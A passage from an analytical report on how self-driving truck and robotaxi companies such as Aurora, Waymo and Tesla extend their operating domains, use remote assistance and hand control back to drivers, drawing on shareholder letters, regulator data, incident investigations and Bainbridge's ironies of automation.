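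cost of local moves ÷ saving per mile = $400 ÷ $0.15 ≈ 2,700 miles

That is more than twice the length of the Phoenix route. Even if the local moves cost only $200, the break-even distance is about 1,300 miles. The subscription makes more sense if the carrier also gets more work out of each truck. If the extra work is worth another 35 cents a mile, the total saving is 50 cents a mile, and hubs break even at 400 to 800 miles.

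A driverless truck can do more work on a long route because it doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest. US rules generally let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before taking a 10-hour break. At an average of 60 mph, a 1,000-mile trip takes about 17 hours without a break and 27 hours with one. On a four-hour trip to Houston, a human driver wouldn't need the break, so a driverless truck saves no time on the trip itself, although it can start its next trip sooner.

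Hubs may also make deliveries less punctual. Ron gives the example of Walmart, which can fine a carrier for arriving too early or too late. If each of the three legs is on time 98% of the time, and delays are independent, all three will be on time only about 94% of the time. A trailer can wait at a terminal to absorb a delay, but that makes the trip slower. Urmson also objects to the work at the terminals, where staff have to uncouple each trailer and attach it to another truck.

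Ron and Urmson each sell a system that they want to drive door to door, so they have an interest in making hubs look expensive. So does Robert Brown of Bot Auto, which carries freight with its own self-driving trucks. He argues that local moves use up the margin "really quick". But the argument against hubs on short routes doesn't depend on their exact figures, because two extra truck movements are hard to justify when the journey between them costs only a few hundred dollars.

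### Highways are "differently hard"

Urmson also considers highway driving "just differently hard" from city driving, not much easier, as developers used to think. Strange things happen on highways less often but at higher speed. Aurora's trucks occasionally encounter pedestrians running across several lanes of 60 mph traffic. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a truck at 65 mph has almost seven times as much as it does at 25 mph. The faster truck also has to detect hazards much further ahead.

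Although this is a good reason to be careful on highways, it does little to justify adding city streets. If the two environments are hard in different ways, evidence from one only partly applies to the other, and a truck that serves customers has to handle both.

Ron says Waabi's software can generalise from one type of road to another, so the company doesn't have to solve each road separately or drive billions of test miles. Waabi could support this claim by publishing results from types of street not included in its system's training. In early 2026, Waabi had not yet begun driverless commercial runs because it was waiting for Volvo to finish the truck.

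The change is smaller than it sounds for Aurora, because its trucks already use ordinary streets between the highway and the terminals. On its July 2026 earnings call, Aurora (2026) described a crash that month on a Fort Worth frontage road, in which a car ran a red light and hit an Aurora truck that an employee was driving manually. The employee had driven more than 2 million miles with a spotless record. Aurora replayed the event and concluded that its system had detected the car nearly six seconds before the collision and would have slowed down in time.

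The example shows how a system that watches every direction at once could help at a junction. But Aurora chose which crash to describe, and it has no similar reason to publicise cases where an employee handled a street better than the software would have.

A customer's yard is less like a public road, because people may walk between parked trailers and other trucks may be reversing. Sasko Cuklev of Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which works with Aurora, says running end to end requires "a higher level of operational precision and integration".

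Leaving the hubs also creates new handoffs. Aurora is testing refuelling at truck stops, where the truck drives itself to the pump and the truck stop's staff fill the tank. Aurora plans to notify the staff automatically when a truck arrives, so that they can secure it, refuel it and release it. At its own terminals, Aurora trains the people who approach a truck and decides who can launch one. At a truck stop, it has to rely on another company's workers to follow the procedure, and those workers need to be sure that the truck won't move while they are beside it.

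### Where hubs still make sense

Kodiak, another developer of self-driving trucks, still puts highways first, as its founder explained to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). This approach makes sense for parcel companies, such as Aurora's customer FedEx, and for carriers that combine small loads from many customers. They already move freight through terminals, so a driverless middle leg adds no local moves.

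Brown thinks there is "not that much" freight of this kind, and Ron expects hub-to-hub to make up 5 to 15% of the future network. Even 5% of American trucking would be a large business for companies that together run very few driverless trucks.

Some customers also value having a person at the end of the trip. McLane, which supplies restaurants, uses Aurora's trucks for long hauls. Susan Adzick, who runs McLane's restaurant business, says its drivers can then focus on "the critical last mile" and remain the face of the company. Even if a truck could drive itself to the door, someone might still have to unload the food and sort out a wrong order.

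A developer can also start with highways on long routes, where local moves add least to the price, and extend the domain as it gathers evidence. Aurora has broadly done this, although it started on a route where hubs make little commercial sense. The approach is safe only if the developer gathers the evidence before each extension, and Aurora has strong financial reasons to keep extending.

### The pressure to expand

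Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. It ended June with nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, and expects to use an average of $190 million to $220 million a quarter during 2026. At that rate the money would last until around the end of 2027, but Aurora doesn't expect to generate more cash than it spends until 2028. It can sell more shares, as it did in the second quarter, but investors will want to see progress.

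Aurora has also made commitments to customers. At the end of July it was running about 25 trucks, and customers had already reserved all 200 of the driverless trucks it planned to have by the end of the year. In April, the trucking company Hirschbach signed a memorandum of understanding for 500 more, with deliveries due to start in 2027. Aurora said in its May letter to shareholders that it expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' sites, which were outside the operating domain it launched with.

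Aurora's revenue target also depends on driving at night and in bad weather. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year.

Now suppose that a truck could run only in daylight, which is half of the year's 8,760 hours, and that bad weather stopped it 40% of the time. Aurora reported that weather "constrained" its driverless operations in Texas about that often in 2025. At an average speed of 60 mph, the most the truck could drive in a year would be:

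8,760 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 60 ≈ 158,000 miles

The truck would miss the target even if it never stopped to load or refuel, so Aurora would have had to give up its business plan to keep its trucks to fair weather and daylight. Its leaders had a lot to lose if a test failed, and they also decide when the evidence is sufficient. This doesn't mean that Aurora rushed the tests.

### How Aurora's boundary moved

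Aurora announced most of the changes to its operating domain in letters to shareholders.

| Date | Change | What Aurora disclosed about validation |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | First driverless runs, between Dallas and Houston | It completed its safety case first, and published its methods and a simulation of past fatal crashes. |
| July 2025 | Night driving | It announced that validation had finished earlier than expected. |
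| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, westbound only | It described how the truck should respond to dust storms, and published an image comparing its sensors in dust. |
| By February 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind | It announced that it had validated driverless operation in these conditions. |
| By February 2026 | El Paso to Fort Worth, and both directions between El Paso and Phoenix | It announced that its new software supported these routes. |
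| March 2026 | Both directions between Dallas and Laredo | It reported validation within six weeks of the first supervised runs. |
| By July 2026 | Between two customer sites in West Texas | It ran supervised trips first, and validated a new type of trailer. |
| July 2026 | New trucks with nobody behind the wheel | It promised to complete a safety case first, and tested the new hardware on roads, on tracks and in the laboratory. |

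The original launch has the strongest public evidence behind it. Awan (2025) reported in *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* that Aurora completed its safety case before it began regular driverless deliveries. Outsiders can read how the company tested the truck, though they can't check all of the results.

Night driving is harder to assess. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect the truck less than it affects a human driver. But more road users are tired or drunk at night, and a broken-down car may have no lights on. Aurora's letters include no test results showing how the truck handles these hazards. They do report that night driving more than doubled the potential use of each truck.

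Aurora was more specific about the extension to El Paso. Dust storms are common on parts of the route and can quickly reduce visibility. The truck should respond as it does in other storms, by slowing down and pulling over if necessary. Aurora also opened the westbound route before the eastbound one, a careful choice because the two directions have different ramps, signs and merges. The step looks like a validated extension, since Aurora identified a new hazard and tested for it before the launch. But one image of sensors working in dust doesn't show how often the truck would respond correctly.

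The change in weather limits is the least transparent. Aurora's launch domain had a numerical wind limit, but the February 2026 letter added "heavy wind" without giving a speed, and it gave no maximum rainfall or minimum visibility. In May Aurora was preparing to validate "more severe rain", so the February domain must have had an upper limit for rain. Without knowing the limit, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence supports it or whether a particular truck has exceeded it.

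The Laredo route raises the question of how much evidence a new road requires. It runs more than 400 miles through Waco, Austin and San Antonio. Aurora began supervised runs in February, told shareholders that month that it aimed to validate the route by the end of March, and met that target. Aurora argues that American interstates are similar enough for the truck's skills to transfer, so a new route mainly needs a new map.

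Aurora's trucks for Werner average about 4,000 miles a week. In six weeks, ten trucks running at that rate could make about 600 one-way trips to or from Laredo. That is enough to find an awkward junction or a map error, but not a problem that occurs once in 10,000 trips. For rare problems, Aurora has to rely on simulation and on what it has learned elsewhere. That may well be adequate if the roads are as similar as Aurora believes, but it hasn't published the results that would let others check.

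Aurora prepared for customer sites more gradually. Its *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes a simple terminal in Phoenix that Aurora designed to resemble the sites it would later serve. Its first driverless route between customer sites runs 60 miles, 80% of them on an interstate, from a yard in Midland owned by the haulage company Detmar to a sand mine in Monahans. The trucks are due to run for more than 20 hours a day. Hubs would make no sense here, because the two local moves to and from them would cost more than the haul. Aurora ran the route under supervision for several months before removing the person behind the wheel, but it hasn't published what went wrong during that time. A private route that the same trucks repeat all day is also much easier to validate than deliveries to hundreds of different warehouses.

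An outside review gives some reassurance about the process. Edge Case, a safety company, audited Aurora's safety case for three months and reported in June 2026 that it was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. Aurora hired Edge Case while expanding its network, so the review covered a period when Aurora might have cut corners. But a finding about the whole safety case doesn't show whether the truck can see well enough in fog. Torc asks an outside assessor to review the evidence for each claim. If developers published such findings for each extension, outsiders could judge each one separately.

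Aurora's delays are also mildly reassuring. It planned to drive in bad weather in 2025 but did not announce that it could until 2026. It planned to launch the new trucks by June but launched them in late July. In early 2026 it reduced its driverless fleet, partly to free up trucks for validating new routes. A company that cared only about its targets would probably have met more of them, although hardware problems could also explain the delays.

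The launch and the El Paso route look like validated extensions, because Aurora disclosed some relevant evidence and the order in which it did things. Outsiders can't judge the night, weather and Laredo extensions in the same way, and they know only a little more about the customer sites. None of the steps shows clear signs of boundary erosion. Aurora says it validated each one first, and it may have done so thoroughly, but for most of them the public has no other evidence.

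### The observer in the cab

A couple of weeks after the launch in 2025, Aurora put a person back in the cab. Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks and had supplied Aurora's fleet, had asked for an observer. Aurora said Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck, but maintained that the truck was safe without an observer.

The observers stayed until Aurora changed trucks. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July 2026 that the company still did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). By then Aurora had bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering company Roush to fit them with its system. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported on 22 July that the new trucks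 had started running between Dallas and Houston with nobody behind the wheel.

The timing affects how much we can learn from Aurora's record, because an observer must have been on board for almost all of the 440,000 driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Aurora counted these miles as driverless because its system did the driving. It did not report in its quarterly letters whether an observer ever intervened or noticed something that led staff to take a truck out of service.

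When Aurora removed the observer, it also introduced a new truck, new sensors, a new computer and new software. These changes should help. For example, the new lidar can detect objects a kilometre away, about twice as far as the old one. But Aurora achieved its clean record with the old hardware and software, so the case for running the new trucks without an observer depends on the tests it did beforehand. Aurora (2025) had said it would complete a safety case for these trucks before using them without an observer.

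### Who else can hold the line

Paccar's request shows that a truck maker can restrict a developer, but its power is limited because Aurora could buy trucks elsewhere. The new fleet may be as safe as Aurora believes, but Aurora did not have to resolve Paccar's doubts before resuming driverless operation.

Ron thinks the truck maker should have the final say on when a truck is ready to run without a driver. A software company that vouches for the truck is vouching for brakes and steering it didn't build. A driverless truck also needs backups for those systems that ordinary trucks lack, and the manufacturer is in the best position to test them. Waabi therefore plans to remove the driver only when Volvo declares the truck ready. Aurora also cannot run Volvo's trucks without a driver until Volvo has validated the trucks' built-in software. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with Aurora's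 system in the first quarter of 2027.

But truck makers have a commercial interest in approving their trucks too. Volvo projects $3 billion in revenue from autonomous vehicles within five years. A manufacturer's approval also covers the vehicle and doesn't establish that the software can handle a crowded yard.

State rules vary. In Texas, a 2025 law requires companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before using driverless vehicles commercially. The company has to declare, among other things, that its vehicle can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. The department can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicle endangers the public, but the initial approval relies heavily on what the company says about its own vehicle.

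California restricted autonomous trucks for much longer and opened its roads to them in 2026. Companies must first test there with a driver on board, and Aurora had applied for permission to do so by July. Aurora chose to run supervised trips on a new route in Texas before removing the driver, but California requires that stage however confident Aurora is that its skills will transfer. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued over the California rules, so the courts may also affect when driverless trucks can operate there.

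Congress could replace these differing state rules. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that includes a national framework for autonomous trucks. At the end of July Aurora was still lobbying for it to become law. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, also wants a national standard that would let a company use the same vehicle in every state. Such a standard could require better evidence for each extension than Texas does now. It could also stop California from requiring its own tests, depending on how much authority Congress leaves to the states.

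## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

A truck that runs between two terminals covers the same roads every day, but a robotaxi has to go wherever its passengers want within a city, so it encounters more situations that its developers didn't plan for. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, handles some of these by letting the car ask a remote worker for advice. The car stays in control of the driving, as Aurora's trucks do, but Waymo has thousands of cars on the road, so its record is a much larger test of the arrangement.

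### What happens when a car asks

Senator Markey sent his questions about remote assistance to seven companies, including Waymo. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, answered in February 2026, and the senator's office published the letter together with Interiano's.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The car sends a request, and Waymo's software assigns it to an available human agent who has passed the test for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and may suggest a path around the van. The car checks the path against what its sensors currently detect, and follows it, waits or rejects it. McNamara cites a video in which a car delays a suggested move because a cyclist is about to cross its path. The exchange usually takes seconds. The agent then returns to a pool and helps the next car that sends a request, so nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip.

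The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer. Some requests are routine, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra precaution in ambiguous situations that the software could confidently handle alone. According to McNamara, the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. The agents' answers therefore matter mainly when the software stays unsure.

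In February Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specialized team in the United States deals with collisions and talks to the police. The median one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

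*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, complains that distance slows answers from the overseas centers. But working from abroad adds only about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, while the agent needs several seconds to read the question and reply. The report's more serious complaint is that agents in the Philippines hold a local driving licence, not an American one, even though they may have to interpret American road rules. Waymo trains and tests them on those rules itself, so the public has to trust the company's own exam.

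### Tesla's staff can drive as a last resort

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025 and gives its remote staff more control over its cars. They can change a car's path, restart its systems, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, if everything else fails, drive it. Karen Steakley, who answered Markey for Tesla, writes that staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

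Tesla uses remote driving to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. According to research cited by Markey's office, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. The low speed removes much of the danger, but the car could still hit a person standing next to it.

Waymo has a more limited version of the same tool. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, an American agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had used this only in training. Both companies have evidently concluded that advice alone may not free every stopped car.

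The table shows what the seven companies disclosed about delays and the powers of their staff. May Mobility, Nuro, Zoox and Motional also develop robotaxis.

| Company | Time for a signal to travel one way | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
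| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, or 500 ms at worst | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also declined to give the ratio of agents to vehicles, although readers can estimate it from the two numbers in its letter.

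California's regulator has since published some data on how often remote staff help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo in the state between July and September 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. McNamara had written that better software was reducing the number of requests per mile, but the rate of these stops was the same as in the previous quarter. Harder driving in new areas might have offset improvements in the software, or the software might have stopped reducing the rate.

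### How many agents a fleet needs

A simple example shows why 70 agents could be plenty on most days and far too few on a bad one. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and that each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is:

3,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 25

If the cars ask independently, chance will move this number up or down by about 5, so it will almost never reach 70. A company could reasonably conclude from such figures that it has more staff than it needs.

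Now suppose that 1,000 cars ask at the same moment. The 70 agents need:

1,000 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 430 seconds

The last car waits about seven minutes, and the average car waits more than three. These waits also depend heavily on how long staff take to answer.

| Time per answer | Agents busy on a normal day | Time to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 25 | 7 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 14 minutes |
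| 90 seconds | 75, so 70 agents can't keep up | 21 minutes |

The waits could be longer in practice, because agents can answer only the types of request Waymo has certified them for. If half of the agents were certified for a given type, the times in the last column would double.

The California data suggest that ordinary demand is much lower than one request per car per hour. Waymo's fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week in February. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, it would have needed help about 117 times an hour nationwide, enough to keep one agent busy if each request took 30 seconds. Waymo presumably had 70 agents because the count of stops leaves out many requests and because collisions take far longer to handle than blocked lanes. It also needs spare staff for emergencies. Without the number of requests and the time each one takes, outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity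 there is.

A lawsuit against Tesla raises a related concern about staffing. A former manager in Houston alleges that he alone supervised 38 test drivers, when Tesla's own standard was one manager for every 15, and that the drivers worked 60 to 80 hours a week (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The allegations concern people who sat in test cars until the spring of 2025, so they are not evidence about Tesla's remote staff.

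### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, in a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood still while they waited.

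Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during San Francisco's December power outage, according to Waymo data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Buses and fire engines got stuck behind some of the cars. In January, Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). The 1,600 figure became public at a city hearing in March.

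Emergency staff who needed the stopped cars moved also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had overwhelmed the agents who could free stopped cars.

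Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This seems mostly right, since the cars could cross a dark junction. However, Waymo had designed them to request confirmation in situations they could often handle. An unnecessary request takes only a few seconds of staff time on an ordinary day, but during a power cut, thousands of cautious requests can occupy the staff that a few cars badly need.

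The power cut also exposed a weakness in the minimal risk condition, which describes the safe state of one vehicle. One car stopped in its lane causes a small delay, but hundreds can block a fire engine's route. Stanford CIS points out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Freeing them may mean moving them in the right order, which is difficult for remote staff who deal with one car at a time.

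Tesla's approach of driving stuck cars remotely wouldn't have solved this either. If each of the 1,600 stops had taken an agent two minutes of driving to clear, 70 agents would have needed about 45 minutes to clear them all. It would be better to have fewer cars on the road when the agents are overloaded. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another center. In effect, this makes support staff capacity one of the limits of the operating domain. In a sudden blackout, though, these measures would have to take effect within minutes, while many of the cars already had passengers.

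### A wrong answer in Austin

In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that is picking up children on an undivided road. By November 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses. According to Waymo's account of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus would set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo finished updating the affected cars' software on 17 November and filed a recall in December.

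On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus while children were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

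The car acted correctly until it received advice. The companies all told Markey that their vehicles will not act on dangerous suggestions, but Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on those assurances. Like an Aurora truck, a car that requests help because it can't interpret the scene has little basis for rejecting the answer. McNamara describes the agents as giving advice, but in this case the agent's answer effectively decided what the car did.

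The agent's error more likely came from misreading the scene or from unclear images than from a slow connection or the lack of an American licence, both of which the senator's staff also ask about. The car was standing still, and the agent worked in Novi, Michigan, not in the Philippines. Five vehicles driven by people passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and seeing them move may have misled the agent.

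Waymo could reduce the danger by making it harder for one person to overrule a cautious decision. If a car has stopped for what might be a school bus, it could stay there until a second staff member confirms the first one's "No" or the bus drives away. Waiting another minute would do little harm, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. This would take more staff time, but only for a rare type of request.

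A simpler remedy was to narrow the domain, and the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while buses pick up and drop off children. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. A restriction by time of day is easy to define and enforce, but many people want a taxi during these hours. Waymo kept its hours and relied on a software fix, after which the January incident happened.

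NHTSA announced in November 2026 that it was examining whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations had been adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator identified took place after Waymo had finished the update. The problem therefore continued, though the update may still have helped, because more of the school days in that period fell after it and people may have become better at reporting incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

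### When pulling over is dangerous

The most serious failure of a robotaxi's attempt to reach a safe state involved a different company, Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath.

Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software mistook the crash for a side impact and followed its programmed response, which was to pull out of traffic. The car moved towards the side of the road and dragged the woman about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

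Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but here the safest option was for the car to stay where it was. The fallback failed because it depended on the software's assessment of the situation, which is most likely to be wrong just after something unexpected happens.

By contrast, a Waymo that hit a student in Santa Monica stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane, according to the NTSB. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. The student had only minor injuries. A short wait for human advice made sense because the car was stationary on a city street, and a person could check that nobody was trapped before it moved.

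However, McNamara writes that Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from an agent. This may be the better rule on a freeway, where another vehicle could hit a stopped car at high speed. But on a slow street, a car that moves without confirmation could repeat Cruise's mistake if its software also misjudged the collision. The letter doesn't describe how the car distinguishes between the two situations.

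### How Waymo's domain grew

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 and then added one city after another. It tests first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It has recently grown much faster, from more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US cities in February 2026 to more than half a million in 15 cities by November.

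In August, California approved an expansion of the service area Waymo reports to the state, from five counties to 18. The approval allows Waymo to offer rides throughout this area, but the company plans to open the new parts gradually.

Weather still limits the service. Walford reports that Uber, which offers Waymo's cars in its app in Austin and Atlanta, has complained about their availability in bad weather. If Waymo is keeping cars off the road in poor conditions, that suggests it respects the boundary even when a business partner objects.

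Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that this kind of staged expansion can work. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The mileage is about 600 times what Aurora's trucks had driven by then. In February, Waymo had reported a 90% reduction in serious crashes over its first 127 million miles, so the results did not get worse as the service grew.

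Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the comparison depends on how it chose the human drivers. Part of the difference also comes from robotaxis having fewer people inside who could be injured. A car with a human driver always has at least one person on board, while Waymo's cars in California drove 41% of their miles without a rider in the second quarter of 2026. Empty cars don't explain the result for pedestrians, though. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured them, and a reduction that large would be hard to explain without better driving.

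Waymo's older miles, like Aurora's, may not reflect how its current vehicles perform, because the company keeps changing its cars and software, as Bryan Reimer of MIT points out. California's data help somewhat because they cover a single recent quarter. Hubbard reports 201 collisions there between July and September 2026, counting even the slightest contact. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

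Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

### Freeways and the limits of a good average

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there. It later offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), which groups the cities differently from Paoletto. Despite the earlier testing, Waymo had to stop freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

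On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and wrote a ban into Waymo's permit on 11 November, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

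Remote assistance does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help. The overall crash record is also a poor measure of the problem. Waymo drove most of its 270 million miles on ordinary streets, and the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in the crash figures. A car that enters a closed lane may miss the workers by luck, so the regulator was right to treat repeated incursions as a warning, even though the company's average was good.

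After both the freeway and school bus problems, Waymo made a correction and kept or resumed the service, and the same kind of incident happened again. A company that fixes a known failure has to show that the new version handles it, just as it would before entering a new city. If Waymo tested its corrections, the tests didn't predict the repeat incidents.

Waymo also had a commercial reason to return to freeways quickly. Hubbard calculates that its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, when it still lacked most freeway access, and rose to about 357,000 in September. Other changes may have contributed, but passengers clearly value faster trips. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the regulator that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could set its own standard of proof when it first took passengers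 onto freeways in other states, but in California it now has to convince a regulator that doesn't profit from the rides.

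## Cars that ask the driver to take over

A robotaxi that gets stuck can wait for advice from remote staff, because its passengers never have to drive. A level 3 car relies on the person in the driver's seat to take over when it reaches the limit of its operating domain, even though that person may be watching a film. Psychologists studied this kind of handoff in industrial plants and cockpits long before anyone sold a level 3 car.

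### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, computers ran many industrial plants under normal conditions, and human operators took over when something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers automated whatever they could and left the operators with the rest. The operators then had to handle the hardest moments with less practice, because the computer did the easy work.

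Physical skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching a computer run the plant, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The computer also tends to hand over control when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

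Bainbridge also cites studies that found even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. People who approve a software agent's actions all day may have a similar problem.

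An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing and what it will probably do next. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act immediately can use only the little information they have. Similarly, a driver who has been steering for ten minutes may know that a motorcycle is coming up on the left, but one who has just looked up from a film doesn't.

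Skill loss may be a smaller problem in cars than in plants, since most owners of a level 3 car still drive by hand much of the time. Poor situation awareness is probably a bigger problem in cars, because the driver has seconds to prepare rather than a quarter of an hour.

Bainbridge advised letting a process shut itself down if this is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A car can stop by itself, but stopping on a motorway has its own risks. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

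### How a takeover request works

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets the main international rules for level 3 cars. It covers systems that do all of the driving on motorway-type roads. The best-known example is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which Germany approved under this regulation.

Suppose a driver turns on Drive Pilot in heavy traffic on a German motorway and starts a film on the car's screen. The car keeps checking that the driver is available to take over. It detects whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and looks for signs of activity such as blinking or head movements. If it hasn't found enough of these in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver.

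Under UNECE's rules, a car that approaches the end of its domain or detects a fault must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the car must also suspend any film it is showing. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must make the warning more intense within four seconds. It keeps driving in the meantime.

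If the driver still doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts, but it can begin immediately if there is a severe failure. When the car can foresee leaving its operating domain, such as at the end of the motorway, it must make the demand early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't take over. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer by itself because there is no time for the driver to take over.

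These rules follow much of Bainbridge's advice. The car makes the urgent responses, and its safety doesn't depend on every driver waking up. But the car may still end up stopped in a motorway lane.

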